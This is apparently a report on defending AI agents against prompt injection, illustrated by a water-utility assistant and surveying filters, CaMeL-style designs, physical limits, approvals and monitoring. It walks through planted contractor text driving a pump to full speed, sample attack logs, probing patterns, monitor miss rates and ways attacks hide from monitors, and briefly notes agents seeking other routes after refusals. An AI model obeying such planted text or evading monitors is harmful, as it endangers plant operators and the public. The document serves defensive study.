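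Filters can also make attacks harder without making them impossible. Against GPT-5 Mini, the automated attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter and 49% with PIGuard, and the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 58 to 82. In the contest, between 1% and 24% of single submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, depending on the model. These odds could deter an attacker who has few chances or fears discovery. Nasr and colleagues call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, mainly for blocking unsophisticated attacks. David C also sees value in making attacks harder, but advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

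The attacker's budget still matters against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% with the full budget. These figures measure the model's own resistance, without a filter. In Anthropic's coding test, the company's injection filter made single attempts much less likely to succeed, but an attacker who kept trying still got through in most scenarios.

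*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was an output filter in ordinary application code, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

This kind of check suited the task because the researchers had planted the secrets and knew exactly what must not appear in an answer. The result does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues, since this attacker may have failed to find a code that would get a secret past the check. A utility cannot list forbidden pump speeds in the same way, because full speed is right when the tank is nearly empty and dangerous when it is nearly full. The check would have to read the tank level and judge the action. According to *Adaptive Evaluation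 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody knew as of June 2026 whether fixed checks on an agent's actions would withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

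## The view that fixed limits outside the model can contain an attack

Some engineers assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and try to limit the damage when it does. They put the limits in ordinary software outside the model, which decides whether each tool call goes through. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a carefully designed system may stay secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable. At the example utility, the contractor's report might still lead the assistant to request full speed, but the gateway could block the request.

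### Privileges that drop with the source

David C's preferred rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it processes, amounts to an intersection of permissions:

assistant's permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ contractor's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the permissions that appear in both lists. Suppose an engineer may read all work orders, read the process history and set the pump's speed, while a contractor may submit reports and read their own work orders. Once the assistant has read the contractor's report on the engineer's behalf, it may only read that contractor's work orders. Reading text from more authors can remove permissions but cannot add any.

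This is stricter than it needs to be, because reading the process history does no harm unless the assistant can also send it somewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a looser principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. They count leaks as harm, so the agent's answer must not contain a link that carries data out. The assistant could still consult the history and answer the engineer, but it could not change the pump's speed.

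The software must apply either rule at every call. ASD's ACSC warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may act on an "allow" decision that no longer holds. For the assistant, that decision expires when a contractor's text arrives. The restriction must then last as long as the text, or anything derived from it, stays in the context or memory. A new session can restore the privileges if no notes carry over from the old one.

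The drawback is that most useful text comes from people who are not authorised to operate the pump, including the manufacturer who wrote its manual. An assistant that consulted the manual before every adjustment would therefore never be allowed to make one. *Trident* (2026), which proposes and tests a design for secure agents, describes this as label creep, in which restrictions accumulate as the agent reads until it can do almost nothing.

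### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to run the pump at the speed recommended in the latest service report. The program might be:

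```
report = read_latest_report("pump 3")
speed = ask_reader("What speed does this report recommend?", report)
set_speed("pump 3", speed)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the report and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. It then passes the report to a "quarantined" model, which can read text but has no tools, and stores the answer as `speed`. Instructions planted in the report reach only the quarantined model and can at most change its answer. They cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the interpreter fetched the report.

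The third line is still dangerous, because the contractor could choose the number. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source, and a value derived from several others takes on all their restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain how such labels combine in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For confidential data, the label lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

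Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. The utility's policy might allow a pump speed only if it came from the engineer's request or from records that contractors cannot edit. Here `speed` came from a contractor, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the engineer had asked for 60% speed, the number would have been in the program from the start and the interpreter would have allowed the call. As with Hardy's capabilities, permission depends on the particular value and its source.

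If the engineer had asked only for a list of open jobs, the program would contain no call to `set_speed`, and the contractor's passage could alter only the list.

### What CaMeL costs

*Trident* re-tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and no attack succeeded in 909 attacked runs for each model. This is a strong result for GPT-4.1, since 34.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using the same model. It provides little evidence of CaMeL's effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every attack without any defence.

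With no attack, CaMeL completed 42% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. With Sonnet 4.5, it completed 46%, compared with 87%. Under attack, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 46% and the undefended agent 57%. The gap was smaller because planted text also distracts an undefended agent from its work.

CaMeL did much worse when the right actions depended on what the agent read. Nearly all of the 45 tasks in ReplanInject, a second benchmark in the same study, are of this kind, such as dealing with the requests in a caterer's email. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information. An engineer who asked the assistant to do whatever the service report recommended would probably see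 similar failures. The tests reused policies written for AgentDojo, though, and a refusal ended the run, so policies written for a utility's own tasks might block less.

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons overstate the usefulness of an undefended agent. Benchmarks let it act freely, but in real use it has to ask a person before each consequential action. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could complete without any approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24%, and FIDES, a Microsoft design that also tracks labels, completed 50%. By this measure, a utility that would otherwise require approval for every pump change benefits from labels, because its agent can complete more tasks without asking.

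### Six design patterns

CaMeL is an example of the most elaborate of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The right-hand column applies them to the waterworks.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never receives the results | Mislead the engineer, who reads the records directly |
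| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the values in planned calls, such as a speed |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no, for the system to combine | Give a false answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and a privileged model handles the results only as named variables | Put false contents in a variable |
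| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values wherever the policy accepts them |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Act through the retrieved records, since only the prompt is removed |

The simplest pattern would cover much of what an engineer wants from the assistant. The model turns "what's open on pump 3?" into a fixed database query, and the results go straight to the screen, so the model never receives text written by a contractor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. That suits a plant well, because its operators can usually list in advance the actions they want.

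### Successors that let the plan change

Later designs try to let an agent respond to the content it finds without giving the content's author control. In FIDES, the planning model can read a hidden variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls unless a person approves them.

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a document as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval and needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the ordinary agent. But an engineer who endorses a service report vouches for every word in it, including any text hidden by the formatting.

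In Progent, a language model writes a set of permissions for each task and updates them as tool results arrive, which lets the attacker's text influence the permissions. *Trident* tested Progent with every update approved, the default in Progent's own evaluation, and attacks succeeded in 7% to 42% of attacked ReplanInject runs, depending on the model.

Trident uses three models. A planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, a reader has no permissions, and a third model writes the task's policy from the user's request before the reader opens anything. An administrator writes a higher-level root policy that neither the agent nor the user can change. The policies can also track the number of calls and earlier values, so they can block a series of small steps that would each pass if checked separately.

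The planner may send the reader questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. An answer chosen from n possibilities counts as log₂(n) bits, so a yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit and a choice among three suppliers or "none" counts as 2. If the answers and error messages total b bits and everything else stays the same, untrusted text can steer the agent into at most 2^b different courses of action. Three yes-or-no answers, for example, allow at most eight. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer.

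In practice the bound is loose. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits on answers alone, enough to select among more than 500,000 courses of action. Even a single bit can do harm if the policy permits the wrong action. A false "yes" to "Is the tank nearly empty?" could be enough to speed up the pump.

The table gives the study's results for GPT-4.1. Where a design asks for approval, the testers granted every request.

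| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success rate, per attacked run | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% |

Trident does well in this comparison, but its own developers ran it. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more of the attacked ReplanInject tasks than Trident did (75% against 64%). On that benchmark, at most 4.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded when testers granted every request, and none would have succeeded if a person had rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. With GPT-4.1, adaptive attacks raised the success rate to 10.0% when testers granted every request. This is some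 of the evidence on adaptive attackers that was missing in June 2026, but it covers only one design and one model. A run took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5, which is acceptable for planning maintenance but slow for an operator with five minutes before the interlock acts.

### When the separation is incomplete

A partial copy of these designs may offer little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) added simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Neither clearly reduced the success of attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which it was measured. The CaMeL-style version checked commands against a policy but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the study is not evidence against the full system. It is still a reason for suppliers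 not to claim that adding a policy check to an ordinary agent contains attacks. Such a check may be easier at a plant, because a tool that sets one pump's speed has far fewer possible uses than a shell.

Some designs put a second language model where the fixed check would go. In Ying, Wang and colleagues' *AgentVisor* (2026), the second model reviews each proposed tool call without seeing the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's request and whether the details match what the user asked for. The average attack success rate fell to 0.65%, with only 1.45% less useful work, but the researchers tested only hand-written attacks. If the second model objects, the agent can revise its call once. The software then carries out the revised call without checking it, which a plant should not accept for a command to a pump.

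### Fixed limits at the plant

The surest limit is a connection that carries data only one way. CISA recommends pushing data out of the plant through one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores where staff can inspect the data. The example utility could copy its process history to the business network every minute and let the assistant read the copy. Planted text would then have no network route to the pump, and the assistant's queries could not overload the working historian. The attacker could still make the assistant give false advice or leak the exported data. Anyone who altered the copy could also mislead the assistant about the state of the tank, so operators should check its advice against the original readings.

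If the assistant needs live data, the utility can give it read-only credentials. The SCADA system itself must enforce the read-only limit on the assistant's account, because written warnings to the model did not prevent a write in veganmosfet's mock SCADA system. ASD's ACSC recommends separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. For example, after an operator approves one speed change, the gateway could obtain a credential that expires when the change is complete. Like one-way transfer, read-only access still leaves the risks of false advice and leaks.

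A utility that does let the assistant write can limit the values it writes. Suppose the pump exactly meets demand at half speed, and the tank level rises in proportion to any speed above that, reaching one percentage point a minute at full speed. If the PLC accepts no speed above 80%, the level rises by 0.6 points a minute. The alarm then sounds after 25 minutes instead of 15, and the interlock acts after 33 instead of 20. If the PLC also raises the speed from 50% by no more than one point a minute, the alarm sounds after 40 minutes and the interlock acts after 48. Operators then have about eight minutes between the alarm and the interlock, up from five, and much longer to notice the change before the alarm.

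The PLC is a better place for these limits than the gateway. The gateway checks a speed only when the command arrives, when a speed of 80% may be reasonable, while the PLC can keep checking as the tank fills. If the PLC lowers the speed to 50% whenever the tank is more than 80% full, the level stops rising there, well short of the alarm. Ordinary automation then provides most of the control, and the model chooses only within a range where a mistake does little damage.

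Some values within that range can still be harmful. At 20% speed, the same tank would empty in just under two hours. A minimum of 40% would extend this to nearly six hours, but demand changes, and half speed may be too much at night and too little on a hot afternoon. An attacker might also have the assistant change the speed every few minutes, which would wear out the equipment without leaving the range, so the PLC should limit how often the speed can change. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so it has no range to limit. The utility would need fixed rules about when a breaker may open, and probably a person's approval.

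Every such rule depends on accurate measurements. If the PLC and the interlock share a level sensor, one false reading can defeat both. Even an interlock that the assistant cannot reach therefore needs its own sensor. With a separate sensor, planted text could still lead the assistant to fill the tank repeatedly to the level that trips the interlock. Each trip would stop the pump, interrupting the supply if the tank ran low before staff restarted the pump.

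CISA also tells operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for switching to it. After several refused requests, the example gateway could cut off the assistant and leave the PLC running the pump at the last speed the operators set. If this was a false alarm, the utility would lose some convenience, but the pump would keep running. The refused requests would also be useful to whoever monitors the system.

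### Who asks for approval, and what the approver sees

Plants can require a person to approve actions that the fixed limits do not settle. ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that follows a planted instruction may also treat the resulting change as routine and not ask for approval. In FIDES, Prudentia and Trident, fixed software decides when to ask, using labels and policies that the model cannot alter.

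Approvals also catch mistakes that involve no attack. If the model misreads which pump the engineer meant, a label showing that the speed came from the engineer will not reveal the error. Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can replace approvals as a defence against attacks but not for every safety purpose, so a plant with perfect labels would still have reason to keep some approvals.

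The approver needs enough information to make a decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in products on the market show only the raw command on a single line. Some ask whether to allow "this action" and give no context. Even an accurate command can give the approver very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run an installation script, which looks routine but, if approved, lets whatever code is in the script run.

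For the pump, a useful request would show the engineer's original instruction, the current and proposed speeds, the tank level, the time to the alarm at the new speed, and the source of the proposed value. Almost anyone would see that something was wrong if "set pump 3 to 100%" appeared beside the instruction "List the open jobs". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone. Ordinary software should produce this information from the logs and labels, because an attacker could influence an explanation written by the model.

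### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on how people handle these requests comes from programmers, who may receive dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

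Anthropic then tested attention directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic was arguing for its automated check as the new default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Its earlier post reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

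*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work, so software should not treat it as a sign of trust. Even after a refusal, agents often look for another way to reach the same goal.

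Some experienced users supervise an agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that these users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. That could work when an agent is slowly filling a tank, but a circuit breaker operates too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

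### Automation bias in control rooms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends, even when other evidence contradicts it. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose track of what the plant is doing. False alarms from an AI system also distract operators and increase their mental workload. CISA does not estimate how often any of this happens.

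There appears to be no published experiment on how control-room operators respond to requests from a language model, so the programmers' results are only a rough guide. Operators know their process well, which should help, but a request might arrive while they are dealing with several alarms.

### The case for rare, well-informed approvals

Defenders of approval can reply that these studies mostly show that approval fails when requests are constant and give little information. Anthropic's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often it appeared. If software settles the routine cases, people have more time for the rest.

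This is a reasonable reply, but making approval requests rare is not enough. In Anthropic's experiment, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The rejected plans are also weaker evidence that users notice danger than they look, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. The information in a request probably matters at least as much as the number of requests, although no study here varied the two separately.

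Trident better shows what approvals can add when other limits are already in place. It made roughly one approval request per attacked ReplanInject run, and only 6% to 9% of those requests showed the attacker's action. Because at most 4.8% of the standard attacks succeeded even when testers approved everything, Trident depends much less on an alert reviewer than an ordinary agent that asks about every step. The attacks that succeeded were mostly on tasks where the agent took its instructions from a document, so the attacker's instruction looked like just another of them. A reviewer would find those cases the hardest to judge.

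At the example utility, pump speed changes within a narrow range could go through without approval, and larger ones could follow the plant's existing approval procedure, as CISA suggests for AI recommendations. The operator would check the request against a second gauge and enter the new speed personally. If nobody responded in time, the gateway would drop the request and the pump would stay at its current speed.

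## What logging and live monitoring can detect

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through. People who favour detection therefore focus on how soon the utility would notice a successful attack. CISA tells operators to cover attacks on AI systems in their incident response plans, because "incidents are inevitable" even after their best efforts at prevention.

Attackers also tend to leave traces before they succeed. David C expects them to need several tries to refine an attack, so a utility that responds to failed tool calls might catch one early. Monitoring can also reveal harm from other causes, such as a mistake by the model or an intruder using stolen credentials. Detecting an overflow does not reverse it, so the value of detection depends on what the record contains and how fast the physical process moves.

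### What a useful record holds

An ordinary plant log would show the attack on the pump as a permitted setpoint change by an authorised account. To recognise it as an attack, staff need to know what the model read and what the engineer asked for. A utility has good reason to record both, whether or not the law requires it to keep logs.

| What to record | Why, at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The model's full input and output | To check whether the contractor's passage was in the context when the model requested full speed |
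| The source, author and trust label of each fetched text | To separate the contractor's words from the engineer's |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and result | To establish what the assistant did and which later steps used the reply |
| Refused and failed calls | To spot an attacker who is still testing |
| Approvals | To find out who approved which value |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions | To find other sessions with the same weakness |
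| Synchronised time | To put entries from different systems in order |
| An identity for the agent alone | To tell its commands from an operator's |
| Changes to the agent's memory and permissions | To find planted text that took effect in a later session |

Much of the advice on what to log comes from the joint guides and from David C, who suggests that a log may need the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. CISA adds that the AI's identity in the log should differ from those of ordinary users and machines. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends linking each tool result to whatever used it later. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that also names the policy version that allowed the call. If a utility found a mistake in one version, it could then find every call that version had allowed.

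Clock synchronisation is easy to neglect. If the PLC's clock ran a minute slow, the pump would appear to speed up before the assistant requested the change, and an investigator might suspect an operator.

The model's full input takes up the most space, because the software normally sends the whole context to the model again at every step. If each of n steps adds m tokens, a log that copies the input every time stores

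m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 20 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. ASD's ACSC warns that such logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to find anything important in them.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing each piece of content once and putting only its hash in the log entries. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different hash. The example would then need about 40,000 tokens of storage plus some short entries, without losing any content.

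### The attack as a log

Suppose the example utility kept such a record. At the start, the pump is running at half speed and the tank is 70% full.

```
   Time      Recorded by   Identity       Entry
1  10:00:02  application   engineer-4     Request: list the open jobs on pump 3
2  10:00:03  application   assistant-1    read_work_orders("pump 3"): allowed, 4 records
3  10:00:03  work orders   contractor-17  Author of record 4127; untrusted; hash 7c1e
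4  10:00:08  gateway       assistant-1    set_speed("pump 3", 100): allowed; approval: none
5  10:00:10  PLC           scada-server   Pump 3 setpoint changed from 50 to 100
6  10:00:14  application   assistant-1    Answer to engineer-4: list of 4 open jobs
7  10:15:20  SCADA         -              Alarm: tank level 85%
8  10:20:20  interlock     -              Pump 3 stopped: tank level 90%
```

Line 1 contains the engineer's request, which gives no reason to touch the pump. Line 2 records the call the model had to make to answer it. Line 3 identifies the author of one of the four records. The hash lets an investigator retrieve the exact text the model received, even if someone has since edited the work order.

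The harmful call, on line 4, passed the gateway's checks without needing anyone's approval. It came five seconds after the contractor's report entered the context. This timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, because other text in the context could also have influenced the model.

In line 5, the PLC confirms that the command took effect. It records the SCADA server as the source, as it would for a change made by an operator, so only the gateway's log entry names the assistant. The answer in line 6 is accurate but leaves out the speed change, so the engineer has no reason to worry. The pump reaches full speed at 10:00:20. If nobody monitors the assistant, the alarm in line 7 is the first sign of trouble.

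### Four detection rules

A detection rule is a condition that software checks whenever a new entry arrives. These four could have caught the attack.

| Rule | Lines compared | Earliest alert | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A write follows untrusted text | 3 and 4 | 10:00:08 | A proper speed change after reading a work order |
| The user's request does not explain the call | 1 and 4 | 10:00:08 | A vague request |
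| Calls keep failing | Entries from earlier sessions | Possibly days before | A faulty script |
| The agent's report does not match the controller's record | 5 and 6 | 10:00:14 | An answer that leaves out an authorised change |

The rule about untrusted text uses the same kind of labels as CaMeL, but it raises an alert where CaMeL would block the call. It therefore suits a utility that finds blocking too disruptive. But if the assistant reads work orders in nearly every session, nearly every write will raise an alert. The utility could limit the rule to speed changes of more than ten points, but an attacker could then reach full speed in smaller steps.

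The utility could use a fixed list of rules to check whether a request explains a call. Under these rules, a request to list, explain or summarise would never justify a write. Free-text requests may need a model to judge them. Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent uses a model to compare the user's messages with the proposed call. A quick first pass flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower second pass rechecks only the flagged calls, reducing the figure to 0.4%.

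In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. It would also be unreliable if the engineer had asked the assistant to follow the service report, because a speed change would then look authorised. Anthropic acknowledges that the check cannot determine where the details of a call came from. The rule about untrusted text covers this case because it depends on their source.

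The rule about failed calls needs a longer view. The week before the attack, the gateway might have recorded these entries:

```
Mon 14:10  engineer-2  set_speed("pump 3", 140): refused, out of range; had read 4098
Wed 09:32  engineer-7  set_speed("pump 03", 100): refused, unknown name; had read 4111
Thu 16:05  engineer-4  set_speed("pump 3", "max"): refused, not a number; had read 4119
```

Each refusal occurs in a different engineer's session and looks like an ordinary mistake. The pattern is visible only if the software groups refusals by who wrote the text the assistant had read, which shows that all three reports came from contractor-17.

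This rule only detects injections that cause the model to make a call the gateway refuses. If the planted text doesn't affect the model's output, there is no call to refuse and the attempt goes undetected. An outside contractor cannot see the refusals. A careful attacker would prefer to practise on a copy of the system, where the utility has no log.

For the last rule, ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs. Comparing the assistant's prose with the PLC's record would raise false alarms, because a summary can leave things out for innocent reasons. A better method is to check each setpoint change, rather than the prose, for a matching request or operator's entry, which line 5 lacks. This would also catch an intruder who used stolen credentials without using the assistant.

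### Detection time against process time

Monitoring prevents harm only if

collection time + analysis time + response time < time until the harm

The interlock on the example tank acts 20 minutes after the pump reaches full speed. If the software collects entries every minute and takes a minute to analyse them, and an operator needs five minutes to respond, the pump slows down again when the tank is about 77% full, so the ordinary alarm does not sound.

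If the software instead checks the log once an hour, and the check is instant, the same five-minute response prevents the trip only when the check runs in the first 15 minutes, a one-in-four chance. Otherwise, the ordinary level alarm comes first. If monitoring takes an hour from start to finish, operators can use it only to explain what happened.

Actual detection times are much longer. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) describes a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, who reported that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours and contained 55% within 48 hours, a containment rate SANS Institute counts as clear progress. The survey covers all kinds of security incident, many of which never threaten a physical process, so it does not measure how fast a control room would notice a rising tank level. However, the figures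 suggest that a utility's usual security monitoring would be far too slow for this attack.

A slower attack leaves more time for detection. At 20% speed the example tank takes nearly two hours to empty, so even an hourly check would normally catch the attack. Fixed limits also leave more time. If the PLC raises the speed gradually and caps it at 80%, the interlock acts after 48 minutes instead of 20, so a monitor that would have been too slow becomes useful.

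Grid switching leaves almost no time for live monitoring. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly a grid can fail. Agora Energiewende's *Reconstruction of the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that three losses of generation totalling 2.2 gigawatts occurred within 20 seconds. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the whole cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting technical factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

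Few wrong commands to a breaker would start a cascade like that, but no person could reliably read an alert, understand it and intervene in 90 seconds. On a grid, software has to check the command before it reaches the breaker, and automatic protection has to deal with whatever gets through. Staff arrange planned switching in advance, so a check that takes several seconds causes little difficulty there.

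### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

No published study has measured monitoring of a language-model agent at an industrial plant. The available figures come mostly from coding and office agents.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (*StepShield*, 2026) measured when a monitor raises an alert as well as whether it does. They used language models to generate runs of coding agents. In some runs, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by stealing data or deleting files. Each monitor judged the agent's proposed actions one at a time, before they ran.

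GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. In 89% of the bad runs it caught, the alert came at the first wrong step or within three steps after it. A set of 847 text patterns caught 86.1% of the bad runs but also flagged 77.8% of the good ones. On average, it raised the alert five steps before anything had gone wrong, and its timing was no better than chance.

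Three steps is too long a delay for a pump, because the first wrong step may be the write command. The judge's typical delay was zero steps, so it would often have stopped the action in time. It did best on destructive actions and worst on subtle changes to permissions, where only 72% of its detections were timely. A change of pump speed looks more like the subtle kind, since the command isn't destructive in itself.

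*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) focuses on prompt injection. Its detector is a small neural network that reads only the log of a run, so it works with any agent whose tool calls are recorded. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained it on a collection of 12,536 artificial runs from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026), with every step labelled. Some of these runs contain an injection that the agent resisted, and others contain harmless content that resembles an attack. The harmless content fooled the language model that Pinjari used to check the data.

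DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijacked runs and flagged none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted. In 98.7% of the hijacked runs, it identified the exact step at which the planted text entered. A utility's staff can use this to decide which source to distrust and which later actions to reverse.

The 12 misses are more worrying than their number suggests. Eight were delayed attacks, in which the agent did some ordinary work between reading the text and obeying it. In 11, the harmful action, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, involved no outside recipient, which is also true of a setpoint change.

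The headline figure may also be too high. A single model generated all the runs, and a crude lookup that uses only the fictional organisation in each run, and ignores what the agent did, classifies 86.9% of them correctly. The runs are only 3 to 11 steps long, and the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

| Monitor | Test | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
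| Felicia and colleagues: GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Generated coding runs | 95.4% of bad runs | 5.6% of good runs |
| Felicia and colleagues: 847 text patterns | The same | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Felicia and colleagues: 23 kinds of fixed constraint | The same | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain: DriftNet | Generated runs in five fields | 98.5% of hijacked runs | 1.5% of ordinary runs, 2.9% of look-alikes |
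| Pinjari and Saint-Germain: keywords and other surface signs | The same | 57.9% | 9.0% and 8.3% |
| Anthropic: check before each call | 1,000 generated data leaks; 10,000 real calls | 94.3% of leaks | 0.4% of real calls |

Anthropic's false-alarm rate is the most realistic figure in the table, because it comes from the company's employees' work. Its detection rates depend more on the test. Using attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the share its check missed from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check does not cover some file edits.

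In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check switched on. This result is weak evidence that the check works, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts without it.

Like filters, monitors raise mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of their judge's alerts would be genuine if 8.1% of runs were bad. If one run in 10,000 were bad, only about one alert in 600 would be genuine. At a utility with 50 sessions a day, the judge would raise about three false alarms daily.

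A utility could also run an injection detector on every tool reply and record its score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 such detectors on harmless replies from simulated office and customer-service tools. The share of replies flagged ranged from none to over 90%, depending on the detector. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. Its false alarms would have interrupted about 60% of the tasks on one benchmark.

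Liu also found that results on one benchmark hardly predicted results on another. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a set of emails, tables and code questions, but only 2.1% of those in agents' tool replies. Its training data included more than a thousand examples from the first set. The best detector on tool replies, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on similar inputs and caught 82.2% of the injections in one agent benchmark and all of those in another. The attacks were fixed in advance, so these figures are upper limits.

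Some monitors look for departures from normal behaviour instead of signs of a known attack. *TraceAegis* (2025) derives rules from an agent's past runs and flags behaviour that breaks them. This should suit a plant, where an assistant does much the same work every week. It would help less if engineers often asked the assistant to change the pump's speed, because the planted command would then look like a routine request.

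### How an attack can escape the monitor

An attacker can hide behind the agent's identity. ASD's ACSC describes an attacker using a procurement agent to approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, and this delays detection. Line 4 of the example log would also look legitimate on its own. It becomes suspicious only when compared with the engineer's request and the contractor's label, and if the label is wrong, only the request remains as evidence.

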